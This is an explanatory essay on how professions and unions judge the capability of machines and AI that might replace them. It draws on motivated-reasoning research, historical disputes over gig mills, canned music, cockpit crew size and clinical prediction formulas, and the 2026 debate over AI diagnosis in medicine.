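# Professions, Unions and Guilds as Judges of AI Capability

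## What makes a profession a motivated judge of AI?

Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reported on an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, which argued that AI rivals or outperforms doctors at five cognitive tasks, including diagnosis. The head of the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US physicians, responded that doctors must stay in the loop. Such disputes are hard to settle because judging whether a machine has diagnosed well takes someone who can diagnose, and the people who can are mostly doctors, whose income and standing depend partly on the answer. Lawyers, translators and screenwriters are in the same position when they judge systems that might take over their work.

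Legislators and hospital boards ask doctors what AI can do in medicine, and few legislators or board members could check the answer. A *practitioner* is anyone who does the work for a living. An *incumbent profession* is an occupation that now does work a machine might take over, and that has organised itself through a licence, union, guild or association. *Capability* is how well a system does a stated task under stated conditions, and a *stake* is what an evaluator stands to gain or lose from the verdict. If stakes pull practitioners' verdicts down, the result is *understatement*, a measured capability lower than the true one.

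### Licences, unions and guilds

A licence is the state's permission to do work that is closed to everyone without one. In most places, only an admitted lawyer may argue another person's case in court. *Becoming, Doing, Being* (Bell and Rogers, 2025) describes the arrangement in law as an exchange. Lawyers accept long training, ethical duties and discipline, and in return they get a protected field of work, money, standing and membership of a distinct community. The state also lets the profession run much of the system itself, including the expulsion of members. *An Institutional Taxonomy of Adoption of Innovation in the Classic Professions* (Cordasco, Gherhes and Brooks, 2021) notes that this self-regulation reduces competition in two ways, because the profession controls who gets the certificate and bans some kinds of commercial rivalry among those who have it.

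A union bargains with employers over pay, hours, staffing and sometimes the introduction of new equipment, and it can call a strike. It usually has no power over who may practise the trade outside the workplaces it covers. The guilds of medieval and early modern Europe came closer to having both powers. A guild of master craftsmen typically had the exclusive right to practise a craft in its town, and it set how long apprentices served, which methods members used and what counted as acceptable work. Modern bodies such as the Writers Guild of America are called guilds but are legally unions.

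The AMA is a voluntary association, not any of these. State medical boards issue the licences, while the AMA lobbies and states what good practice is. These differences determine how a body can act on a low opinion of AI. A union can write a limit on AI into a contract with one employer, while a licensed profession can ask the legislature to keep AI out altogether. The legislature will probably consult the profession about whether the AI is any good.

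### Jurisdiction

The standard account of why occupations guard particular tasks comes from a 1988 study by the sociologist Andrew Abbott. He divided professional work into diagnosis (working out what kind of problem the client has), inference (reasoning about what might help) and treatment (doing something about it), according to the summary in *Generative machine learning in professional work and professional service firms* (Faulconbridge, Elmholdt and colleagues, 2026). A profession's *jurisdiction*, its recognised and often exclusive control of a set of tasks, rests on its members' claim to the expertise those steps need. Professions compete for jurisdiction, and a newcomer can reopen disputes over boundaries they had settled.

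On this view, a test of AI diagnosis is also part of a dispute over which work belongs to physicians, and medicine has had many such disputes. The AMA campaigns against what it calls "scope creep", the widening of the tasks that other health workers may perform. In June 2026 it adopted a policy against using the word "provider" for physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage*. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a framework subtitled "An Enduring Scope of Practice", gives physicians a role in defining which responsibilities should remain physician-led and which could pass to other staff, patients or technology. The American College of Physicians, the association of internists, appealed to medicine's "societally granted privilege of self-regulation" in a September 2026 position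 paper quoted by epocrates, a clinical reference service. Both organizations state their positions openly, and the AMA also writes that it does not aim to preserve every task physicians perform today. But an organization that helps decide which tasks belong to physicians has an interest in the results of tests of AI.

Cordasco and colleagues predict that professionals will welcome tools that speed up existing routines and resist tools that demand new skills or take over the most knowledge-intensive tasks. They add that a profession can resist collectively even when many members privately don't mind, because each member expects disapproval from the others. Their paper is conceptual, and they don't test these claims, but it suggests that doctors are more likely to understate the capability of a diagnostic tool than that of a transcription tool.

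### How sincere people reach convenient verdicts

*Motivated evaluation* is judgement shifted towards the conclusion that suits the evaluator. It usually involves no intent to deceive, so calling a profession a motivated judge does not accuse it of bad faith.

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) proposes that a person who wants to reach a certain conclusion searches her memory for facts and rules that would support it, then tries to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. If she can't build one, she gives the conclusion up. She doesn't notice that her search was one-sided, or that she might have built the opposite case if she had wanted the opposite conclusion. Psychologists call this an "illusion of objectivity".

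In one of Kunda's studies, people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the risk as serious. Among men, heavy and light consumers showed no such difference. In a follow-up by Sherman and Kunda, readers threatened by a finding listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated those methods as less sound, though they could still tell the strong parts from the weak ones. If doctors respond similarly, a doctor reading a paper in which AI diagnoses better than doctors would understand the argument but judge a small sample somewhat more harshly than a reader with nothing at stake. Kunda concedes that prior beliefs alone, without any influence from wishes, could explain the results of many experiments of this kind. The caffeine study was an attempt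 to rule out that explanation, since men presumably held the same beliefs about caffeine as women did. The explanation is much harder to rule out for doctors, because their prior beliefs about diagnosis include a great deal of knowledge.

A closely related effect is *self-serving bias*, in which people's estimates of what is fair, or of what a neutral party would decide, shift towards their own advantage. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a series of experiments and attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports an experiment in which 98 business students, in pairs, read the same 27 pages about a road accident in which an injured party was suing for $100,000. They were randomly assigned to play the plaintiff or the defendant. Before bargaining, each student guessed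 what a judge had awarded on the same papers, and earned a reward for a close guess. The judge had awarded $30,560. In the 26 pairs who went straight to their guesses, the plaintiffs' figure exceeded the defendants' by $21,783 on average, even though both sides had the same information and a reason to be accurate.

The other 23 pairs first had to write down the weaknesses of their own case. Their gap was $4,676, and only 4% of them failed to settle, compared with 35% of the rest. The same researchers had earlier tried just telling people about the bias, which had no effect because disputants expected their opponents to show it and thought themselves immune.

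The general size of the effect is less certain. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes, step by step, an earlier version of the experiment that varied whether people learned their role before or after reading the file. The idea was that it is easier to read with a slant than to change a view one has already formed to fit that slant. When Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated that design, pairs who knew their roles beforehand again settled less often, but the effect was substantially smaller.

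Motive may not be the only source of bias. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, had law students argue randomly assigned sides of a mock Supreme Court case, then asked them who would win. More than half of the petitioner's advocates predicted a win for the petitioner, compared with fewer than a fifth of the respondent's advocates. In most of the classes, the students had held their roles for 40 minutes or less. Reminding them to answer as "a neutral, sober observer" made no detectable difference. Spamann avoids the term "motivated reasoning" because earlier research found that the bias persisted after people had left the role and no longer had a reason to want a particular answer. If that is right, removing an evaluator's financial interest would not necessarily make the evaluator neutral.

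These subjects were students, but there is weaker evidence from outside the laboratory that professionals show self-serving bias too. As Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie* recounts, Babcock and Loewenstein found it when they asked school board presidents and the heads of teachers' unions in Pennsylvania which other districts were comparable to their own, a choice that affects what counts as fair pay. Autor notes that this was a survey, not an experiment, and that some answers may have been bargaining tactics.

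### "Cannot" and "should not"

Even without bias, practitioners' verdicts would be hard to interpret, because people mix separate claims together. "AI can't replace doctors" may mean that the system cannot do the task, that nobody should allow it to, or that it would harm the people who do the task now. Only the first claim is about capability. The other two may well be correct, since a society might want a person to be accountable for a cancer diagnosis whatever the machine's error rate, and losing a livelihood is a real harm.

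At the AMA's annual meeting in June 2026, claims about what AI can do were mixed with claims about what it should be allowed to do. The AMA announced its new AI policies with a statement from its chief executive, John Whyte, that AI "cannot replace physician judgment". "Cannot" could mean either that AI is unable to do so or that it must not be allowed to, and the policies announced with the statement are rules. The floor debate, as described in *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), had the same ambiguity. Avani Patel, a Mississippi physician, repeated another delegate's story of a program that diagnosed diabetes after misreading the figure 11.2 in a patient's lab results. The figure was the patient's haemoglobin, but the program mistook it for HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar on which 11.2 would point clearly to diabetes. The story is thin evidence about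 capability, since it is a second-hand account of one error and doesn't show how often the program, or a tired doctor, makes that mistake. Patel used it to support a requirement that medicine remain under physician oversight, but named no error rate at which the requirement would lapse. Leanna Knight, a delegate from Rhode Island, granted that AI might one day be more efficient than doctors, but still opposed independent AI prescribers and spoke of the huge sacrifices people make to become physicians. Her argument did not depend on the lab error, which leaves one anecdote as the basis for concluding that the delegates had found AI incapable.

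People can judge what AI is able to do separately from whether it should replace professionals. NPR's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that the researchers behind that result said it did not support replacing doctors with AI.

### Stakes differ within a profession

Professionals have a financial stake in AI, but that stake depends on how they earn their income. Many professional firms are partnerships, and Faulconbridge and colleagues observe that the first uses of generative AI most directly affect the typical tasks of junior staff. When software drafts a contract, a partner who owns the firm may profit, while the trainee who used to draft it may lose both the work and the experience it provided. Two equally honest lawyers in the same office can therefore have opposite incentives when they judge how capable the software is.

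Liability gives most practitioners a separate and good reason to demand more of AI than they would in an even-handed comparison. Bell and Rogers describe lawyers filing case law that AI had invented; in one Australian matter, the regulator afterwards changed the lawyer's conditions of practice. A lawyer who ignores a tool that would have been right seldom hears from the regulator. This imbalance will last at least until courts start to treat not using AI as negligence.

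Status and identity are less tangible. Professionals come to see themselves through the tasks they have mastered, usually during a long apprenticeship. Bell and Rogers think the threat is sharpest for new entrants, who must complete the full training while its reward becomes doubtful. Knight, who spoke of sacrifices, represented the AMA's section for residents and fellows, who are doctors still in training. A retired doctor has no fees to lose and pays no malpractice premium, but may have spent forty years building an identity on the view that diagnosis takes a physician. Spamann's point about slants that outlast roles suggests that retirement does not remove the bias. These contrasts are inferences from who gains what, not measurements.

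Interviews with 72 physicians give firmer evidence that members of a profession do not all want the same things from AI. *Same Threat, Different Futures*, a paper on the programme of an August 2026 sociology conference, found that doctors disagreed about whether to protect their analytical work or their care of patients. They also disagreed about whether to do that by working themselves or by overseeing the technology. Some wanted to keep analysing cases themselves with AI's help, while others would let AI do the analysis and check its output. A third group would hand over the analysis to have more time with patients. The doctors most relaxed about autonomy wanted to supervise AI that did the analysis on its own, so that they could reach more people. Women leaned towards doing the work themselves and men towards oversight. US-trained doctors cared more about analytical control, and doctors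 trained abroad cared more about providing care.

The interviews covered these doctors' hopes and did not measure how they would score an AI system. But the interviews make it unlikely that all physicians have the same stake in how well AI performs. A doctor who would gladly delegate diagnosis loses little if a machine turns out to be good at it, and one who hopes to extend care to millions through AI might even overrate it. The result of an evaluation could therefore depend on which doctors the evaluator recruits.

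### The opposite interest

AI developers and their investors have the opposite incentive, because a favorable verdict sells the product and raises the value of the shares. Kunda's mechanism works in either direction. An engineer who has spent two years on a diagnostic model will easily recall the benchmarks it won and see what was unfair about the ones it lost. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist whose firm was an early investor in OpenAI, is one of the four authors Medical Economics lists for the JAMA essay. Developers and investors also slide from "the system outscored doctors on these cases" to "the system is ready to replace them". Arjun Manrai, one of the researchers in the NPR story, expected some companies to use his team's results that way.

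A stake in the outcome is a reason to test a judgement, but it does not refute it. Khosla's investments do not make the essay wrong, nor does the AMA's membership make Whyte wrong. The program in Patel's story either misread the haemoglobin figure or it didn't, regardless of who benefits from the story. Dismissing everyone with a stake would also exclude most of the people able to tell a good diagnosis from a plausible one.

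Disagreement between doctors and developers doesn't show which side is wrong either. Spamann notes that when law students randomly assigned to opposing sides predict different outcomes, at least one side must be biased, but it could be only one. Doctors and developers weren't randomly assigned their roles, and they know different things, so a gap between their verdicts may reflect knowledge as well as bias, and separating the two takes a formal model. The business students' guesses could at least be checked against the $30,560 set by a judge with no side in the case. A dispute over AI diagnosis needs a similarly independent standard.

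## How did guilds, unions and professions judge earlier machines?

Cloth is easier to judge independently than a diagnosis, because a buyer can handle a finished piece without knowing how to make one. In 1806 a committee of the British House of Commons considered whether a machine could finish woollen cloth as well as the men who did it by hand. Similar disputes followed over cinema orchestras, airline cockpits and psychological assessment. In each case, practitioners said the work would suffer without them, and there is at least some evidence from outside the profession about whether they were right.

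### Gig mills

Newly woven woollen cloth is rough. Finishers brushed it with teasels, which are prickly seed heads, to raise the nap (the loose surface fibres), and then cropped the nap level with heavy hand shears. A gig mill did the brushing with a revolving cylinder covered in teasels. Parliament had banned gig mills under Edward VI, in the mid-sixteenth century. When clothiers brought a machine of that name into Wiltshire in about 1802, workers rioted, according to *The Industrial Revolution*, an economic history. But clothiers in Gloucestershire had already used similar machinery for some time, and nobody was quite sure that the machine was the one Parliament had banned.

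The workers wanted Parliament to enforce existing laws. In 1803 the master clothiers obtained a temporary suspension of the woollen statutes. Gloucestershire weavers complained in a petition, printed in Hansard (the record of parliamentary debates), that the masters had promised a general revision of the laws, never produced one, and asked for a further suspension late in each session. They wrote that the masters were meanwhile growing rich by breaking laws that guaranteed employment as a reward for long service, and doing so through practices "injurious to the ultimate reputation of the fabric". The petition covered the woollen laws in general, not just gig mills, and its claims about quality and livelihood appeared in the same sentence.

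By March 1806, the finishers of Yorkshire and Lancashire had petitioned for three years running. They and their counterparts in Wiltshire, Somerset and Gloucestershire put their case to the committee through counsel, Randle Jackson, and then published the 79-page *The speech of Randle Jackson, Esq*. Their case was strong. The statutes were still law, so the masters should have had to justify any change, and a man who had served a seven-year apprenticeship had made a large investment in reliance on them. The weavers' word "ultimate" also matters, because cloth can look good on the day of sale and wear badly, and a finisher could foresee that better than a member of Parliament.

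The finishers may have been right that the gig mill spoiled some cloth. William Hirst, a Leeds manufacturer whom *The Industrial Revolution* cites in a footnote, later claimed that Yorkshire cloth made before 1813 could not stand finishing on a gig mill, although West of England cloth could. Hirst was promoting himself, since he also claimed to have made the first Yorkshire cloth that a machine could finish with good results. But if he was right, a Yorkshire finisher who told Parliament in 1806 that the machine spoiled cloth was accurately describing the cloth he handled.

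The committee mainly considered the quality of the work. Once its members were convinced that the gig mill did not injure the fabric, and did the job at least as well as hand workers, they had little interest in reviving the ban. Their view relied on witnesses, so it was only as reliable as the testimony, but Gloucestershire's experience supports it. Clothiers there had used such machinery longest, and the House of Commons' *Report from the Committee on the state of the woollen manufacture* refers to the "acknowledged excellence" of cloth from the West of England, which included Gloucestershire.

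The committee members were not neutral either. They credited machinery with making British exports better and cheaper, and called it a man's birthright to employ his capital as he chose. Lord Henry Petty, seconding the motion in the House to set up the committee, had said that employers, workers and the country all had the same interest. A committee with these views might well have let the ban lapse even if the gig mill had done slightly worse work.

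The members were less successful as forecasters. Small Yorkshire clothiers, who worked at home with their families and a few journeymen, feared that factories would ruin them. The members concluded that this fear was, "at present at least", without foundation, because output of broad cloth in the district had risen from 190,332 pieces in 1792 to 300,237 in 1805, and all the factories together made at most 8,000 pieces a year. The committee also treated the new shearing frames, which cropped the nap and let Leeds employers dispense with some of their men, as outside its inquiry. Over the following decades the factories did displace the home clothiers, and machines took over cloth finishing as well. The workers were therefore largely right about how machinery would affect them, although they had mostly been wrong about what the gig mill could do.

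### Canned music

After *The Jazz Singer* appeared in 1927, cinemas with sound equipment no longer needed orchestras. *Music and Sound in Silent Film* quotes Joseph Weber, president of the American Federation of Musicians, opening the union's campaign against synchronised sound in 1928 with the words "You cannot mechanize art". The union then taxed its members 2% to pay for a publicity fund. *Music history musicians vs the talkies*, an account by the union's own Local 802 branch, puts the fund at $1.5 million by the end of 1928.

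According to Black Gate's *A Robot Has No Soul* (2018), the union spent about $500,000 on advertisements in 617 American and Canadian newspapers. Many showed a sinister robot playing an instrument. One, which Ptak (2016) reproduces, invited readers to rebuke the idea that mechanical music was "adequate fare for the American intellect". Another, in *The Nation*, called recorded music "a pale shadow of real Music", according to the history site Bunk. The cinema trade paper Exhibitors Herald World (1929) reported that the union did not absolutely oppose canned music, and that 5,000 musicians had already lost their jobs at a time when 30,000 union members worked in theatre orchestras.

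Ptak thinks the musicians had a point about the sound. The recorded players may have been as good as those in the pit, but loudspeakers around 1930 were poor. The campaign asked readers to send in a form and join a Music Defense League, not to compare live and recorded music. Sending in a form was much easier than giving up talking pictures, and audiences kept going to them, even bad ones. Strikes in Des Moines, Omaha, Seattle and Chicago failed to stop the layoffs, and most cinema musicians were out of work within two years.

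Box office sales are weak evidence about musical quality. Audiences were choosing recorded music and spoken dialogue together, and cinema owners had a strong reason to prefer soundtracks because they saved on musicians' wages. Few people had the chance to pay a little more for the same talking picture with a live orchestra. The sales show that recorded music was good enough for most cinemagoers, which decided whether the musicians kept their jobs, but they don't show that it sounded as good as a competent pit orchestra.

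According to *Music and Sound in Silent Film*, some supporters of live music at first welcomed synchronised sound because they thought it would raise audiences' expectations everywhere and create more work for union players. They were so sure that live music was better that they didn't see the commercial threat.

### The third seat in the cockpit

The argument over the size of airline crews left much better evidence, because aviation authorities count accidents. It began long before jets arrived. In 1948 US regulators required a flight engineer, who monitored engines and other systems, on every transport aircraft with a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with an assessment of workload and approved the DC-9 for two pilots, and in 1967 it did the same for the Boeing 737. Union pressure still kept a third crew member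 in the cockpit at some airlines, and United flew the 737 with three until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

In August 1980 the FAA approved another two-pilot jet, the DC-9-80. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest US pilots' union, objected. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported that President Reagan appointed a task force in March 1981, after an agreement with the union averted a walkout.

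None of the panel's three members came from a union, an airline or a manufacturer. John McLucas, the chairman, ran a division of a satellite company and had headed both the Air Force and the FAA. Fred Drinkwater ran aircraft operations at a NASA research centre and had spent 15 years flying large jets. Lieutenant General Howard Leaf was the Air Force's inspector general and a former test pilot. The members therefore had flying expertise but were not airline pilots with jobs at stake. The panel was not fully independent, though, because it was reviewing a decision by McLucas's former agency, the FAA. It borrowed most of its technical staff from NASA and the Air Force, and held ten days of public hearings and a separate hearing for witnesses to rebut one another.

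ALPA argued that a third crew member provided a margin of safety. Two pilots could be overloaded at difficult moments, and a third person could help spot other aircraft and assist if a pilot collapsed. ALPA also doubted that automated systems were as reliable as manufacturers promised. The manufacturers and airlines replied that two-pilot jets had an excellent safety record and that a third person with too little to do could distract the others. Some pilots' groups agreed with them. In the *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (1981), McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf refused to attribute the dispute to jobs on one side and profit on the other, noting that an airline's bankruptcy hurts pilots and a crash hurts manufacturers.

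They compiled their own record of 230 accidents involving scheduled US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. Investigators had named a crew member as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
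| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the top row was statistically significant, and turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747 accounted for most of it. Three-person crews did better in the bottom row, but the task force gave more weight to rates per departure because most accidents happen near airports. The task force concluded that the accident record showed no safety advantage for either crew size.

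The task force also found faults in the FAA, Boeing and ALPA studies. The FAA had inconsistently applied its own rules for excluding irrelevant accidents. Applying them properly excluded 50 more accidents and changed the two-person crews' accident rate from significantly lower than that of three-person crews to slightly, but not significantly, higher. The task force still agreed with the FAA's basic conclusion that two-person crews were flying as safely as three-person crews. Boeing's data were sound, but Boeing inferred that smaller crews were safer without showing that crew size had caused the difference. ALPA objected that Boeing had grouped dissimilar aircraft, but did the same by adding turboprops, which had more crew-related accidents, to the two-person group.

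A trial by United and ALPA in the late 1960s seemed to prove the value of a third crew member, who spotted other traffic sooner and more often than either pilot. McLucas and colleagues thought this "neither surprising nor significant", since everyone in the cockpit had a vested interest in the result. Pilots who wanted to keep the third seat could have produced this result without cheating, if the third crew member looked out of the window harder than usual and the other two relaxed a little.

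Some evidence did favour ALPA. In a voluntary reporting system run by NASA, two-person crews reported significantly more deviations from their assigned altitude, and more trouble with distractions. Three-person crews reported near collisions that they had noticed in time to act, and in 37% of these the third member had seen the other aircraft first. The task force discounted these reports because nobody verified them and most did not include the crew's size. Official records of near collisions favoured two-person crews, with 15 per million departures compared with 25 for three-person crews.

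ALPA had wanted a more direct test, in which crews of two and three would fly the same demanding scenarios in a simulator. The FAA instead had its own pilots and the manufacturer's fly the DC-9-80 on a simulated airline schedule, and they agreed unanimously that two people could handle it. ALPA reviewed the log sheets from those flights and pointed to numerous errors made under what everyone called a low workload. The task force rejected side-by-side testing of the two crew sizes because it thought training, personality and cockpit design would obscure any difference. It may have been right, but it therefore ruled on the need for a third crew member without an experiment designed to measure that person's value.

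In July 1981 the three members unanimously found that the DC-9-80 was safe with two pilots and that safety did not justify a third. They expected the same of the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, subject to certification. They still thought that the opinions of test pilots, FAA pilots and ordinary airline pilots might be the best available measure of workload, and they recommended adding airline pilots to the FAA's certification teams. They also noticed that pilots used to three-person crews tended to doubt that two were as safe, while pilots used to two did not, so the disagreement reflected pilots' experience as much as their stake in the outcome.

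Two-pilot crews became the norm, and airlines grew safer. ALPA itself now writes in *Aviation's Safeguard* that testing proved the two-person crew safe.

### One pilot awake

ALPA now defends the two-pilot cockpit. Manufacturers have proposed "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise on a long flight while the other sleeps. A further step would be an airliner with only one pilot for the whole flight. ALPA opposed reduced crews in *A Gamble with Safety* (2024), and in December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation, whose member unions represent millions of transport workers, joined the pilots' campaign. ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* quotes union leaders who call the plan cost-cutting. The stakes look the same as in 1981, but the regulator's evidence has so far supported the pilots.

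The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace research centres, neither of which builds airliners or represents pilots, to study whether a lone pilot in cruise could be as safe as today's two. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed people in the industry, ran a large survey and put crews through two simulator experiments, one of them in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024.

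*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes what is lost when one pilot sleeps and the other flies alone. Each pilot normally checks the other's decisions. In one simulator scenario, the lone pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion and did not correct the mistake until the resting pilot returned and they worked through the choice together. A pilot who has just woken may think poorly for up to 35 minutes. An earlier simulation found that pilots notice a colleague's incapacitation in about 90 seconds on average, and the researchers judged that existing sensors could not detect it as reliably. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet visits, and the planned solo periods last two to two and a half hours.

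Not all of their results went against the manufacturers. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not a solo period had just been cut short, and the simulator runs showed no effect of sleepiness on performance, though few pilots took part. Almost all participants in another experiment worried about losing cross-checks, but they were pilots and had the same reasons to worry as ALPA's members. The diversion error is better evidence than these worries because it was something a pilot did rather than an opinion.

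The manufacturers weakened their own case by withholding details of the systems meant to support a lone pilot, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would work. In FLYER, the European pilots' association quoted the study's key finding that nobody could currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports the same finding for flights with one pilot throughout, with current cockpit designs as the reference. EASA wants more research and new technology before it recommends going ahead. It is still interested in automation, and Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency was moving towards requirements for particular uses of AI in aviation.

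"Cannot demonstrate that it is as safe" is a weaker claim than "is less safe". The 1981 task force could not demonstrate a difference in safety between crews of two and three either, and it let the smaller crew fly. The outcomes differed partly because the burden of proof in 2025 lay with those who wanted fewer pilots on duty. But the task force also had data from more than 19 million departures by two-person jets, and no airline has a comparable record with one pilot awake and the other asleep. The pilots are right that the case for solo cruising is unproven, but whether it is dangerous is still open, and a better cockpit could change the answer.

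### Clinicians and formulas

Psychologists argued about a machine of a humbler sort, an equation. Clinical psychologists routinely predict whether a patient will relapse, a prisoner will reoffend or a student will fail. They gather test scores, life history and impressions from interviews, then combine them in their heads. The alternative is to combine the facts by a fixed rule, for example:

predicted grade = a + b × (school rank) + c × (aptitude score)

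The constants come from the records of earlier students, and a clerk can do the sum.

In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviewed the studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. Between 16 and 20 studies qualified, depending on how strictly they were chosen, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinician or better. In one study, counsellors predicted new students' grades after interviewing them and reading their files. A two-variable equation did at least as well without using the interviews.

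Lewis Goldberg's *Diagnosticians vs. Diagnostic Signs* (1965) shows how simple such a rule can be. The task was to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Goldberg's rule added the scores on three MMPI scales, subtracted the scores on two others, and classified the patient as psychotic if the total reached a fixed cutoff. It matched the hospital diagnosis for 70% of 861 patients. The 29 clinicians and trainees who judged the same profiles averaged 62%, and the best of them reached 67%.

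*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove, David Zald and colleagues, pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and was for many years the largest test of Meehl's conclusion. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were close. The clinicians' experience made little difference. Clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, which they tend to value highly.

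When the clinician and the formula are equally accurate, the formula is still preferable because it costs almost nothing to run. But the meta-analysis compares ways of combining information, not ways of collecting it. Many formulas need inputs that only a trained person can supply, such as a rating of how disturbed a patient seems. A psychologist who claimed to notice things a clerk would miss could be right, and still do better to let the clerk enter those observations into a formula.

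Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal and Formal Prediction Procedures* (1996) collected and answered clinicians' many objections to statistical prediction. A common objection was that statistics describe groups, whereas a clinician treats one person. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl had already replied in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that someone forced to play Russian roulette once would still care whether the revolver held one bullet or five. Others proposed using both methods together, but the two sometimes disagree. If the formula favours parole and the psychologist opposes it, the parole board has to follow one of them. Some clinicians considered it dehumanising to decide a person's future by arithmetic, but Grove and Meehl thought it worse to use a method that was wrong more often.

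Two objections are stronger. The first is that a formula fitted in one hospital may fail in another with different patients, and the only remedy is to check it there. Meehl himself raised the second in 1954. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula. However, clinicians who are allowed to overrule a formula tend to find such exceptions too often, and Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that their corrections usually lower accuracy. The objection justifies overruling a formula in rare and obvious cases, and only a record of past corrections can show whether a clinician keeps to those.

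Grove and Meehl also speculated about why so many psychologists resisted the findings. Their suggested reasons included fear of technological unemployment, threatened self-image, attachment to theories and poor training in statistics, but they didn't measure any of these. Meehl had interests on both sides, since he practised psychotherapy and had helped to develop the MMPI's scoring. The better reason to believe him is that other researchers could count how many predictions came true, and they did so 136 times.

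### What the disputes have in common

Practitioners were often right about particular faults. Yorkshire cloth may have suffered in a gig mill, early loudspeakers were bad, two-person crews did report more altitude errors, and formulas do miss unusual facts such as a broken leg. Practitioners went wrong when they concluded from a fault that the machine did the whole job worse, or judged every later machine by the current one. Hirst's cloth and better loudspeakers removed two of those faults within a few years. ALPA was more careful in 1981, when it conceded that the third crew member might one day no longer be needed.

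Accident counts and later grades carried more weight in the disputes over capability because neither side could adjust them to suit itself. Expertise alone did not settle the disputes, nor did exposing someone's motives. Where such records were missing, the argument either stayed open, as with solo cruising, or ended for other reasons, as in the cinemas. Practitioners were better at predicting how machines would affect them. The Yorkshire clothiers, for example, predicted the fate of their trade more accurately than the committee that reassured them.

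These cases should not be used to estimate how often practitioners misjudge machines, because they are famous disputes and therefore a biased sample. People remember a profession that fought a successful machine, partly because the defeat makes a good story. When craftsmen reject a useless machine, its maker goes out of business and the dispute leaves little record. Quiet acceptance also leaves little record, so the many accountants who were glad to have a calculator are missing too. Nor are the cases equally informative, since one rests on 136 studies and another on ticket sales. They do show that practitioners with a stake can understate what a machine does, and that they can be right when their opponents have a stake too. Measuring how often each happens would require studies that choose their cases before anyone knows who won.

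## How do professional bodies and unions shape the assessment of AI today?

Professional bodies and unions seldom test AI systems themselves, but they influence what others test and how much a good result counts through public statements, licensing, official testing, union contracts and safety rules. Nobody yet knows who is right in the current disputes over AI, and often the two sides disagree less about what AI systems can do than about who may use them and on what terms.

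### The JAMA essay and its critics

In August 2026, JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay that drew a public reply from John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive. Its authors are Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania and former White House adviser; Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at the university; Vinod Khosla; and Khosla's son Neal. They claim that AI rivals doctors at five cognitive tasks, and predict that AI working alone will also beat doctors who use AI and will be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

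Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes three comparisons of AI systems with physicians. In 159 simulated consultations, physicians judged how well Google's AMIE system and human doctors drew out the patient's complaints, rating AMIE favourably 97% of the time and the doctors 50%. OpenAI's o3 model listed the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. Of 56 difficult cases, Microsoft's diagnostic system solved about four times as many as physicians did, at 19.1% lower cost per case.

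These gaps are large, but not all the comparisons were fair. Microsoft's system beat physicians who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet, all of which doctors would normally use for a baffling case. The AMIE result is harder to dismiss, and it also counts against the idea that doctors always mark machines down, since the judges were doctors. The essay's best evidence from real patients is a 2023 randomised trial in type 2 diabetes. Patients reached their optimal insulin dose in a median of 15 days when a voice-based AI adjusted it, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. But adjusting insulin is a narrow task with a clear target, so the trial is a poor guide to how well AI can diagnose.

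A more provocative claim is that a supervising doctor makes good AI worse. The evidence cited is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which adding a person lowered performance when the AI alone was better than the person alone and raised it when the person was better. Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that doctors who correct a system that is right 99.9% of the time can also introduce errors. Meehl's followers had earlier made a similar point about clinicians who overrule formulas.

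The condition is easy to write down. Let *e* be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the doctor corrects, and *f* the share of the AI's right answers that the doctor changes to wrong ones. Supervision reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

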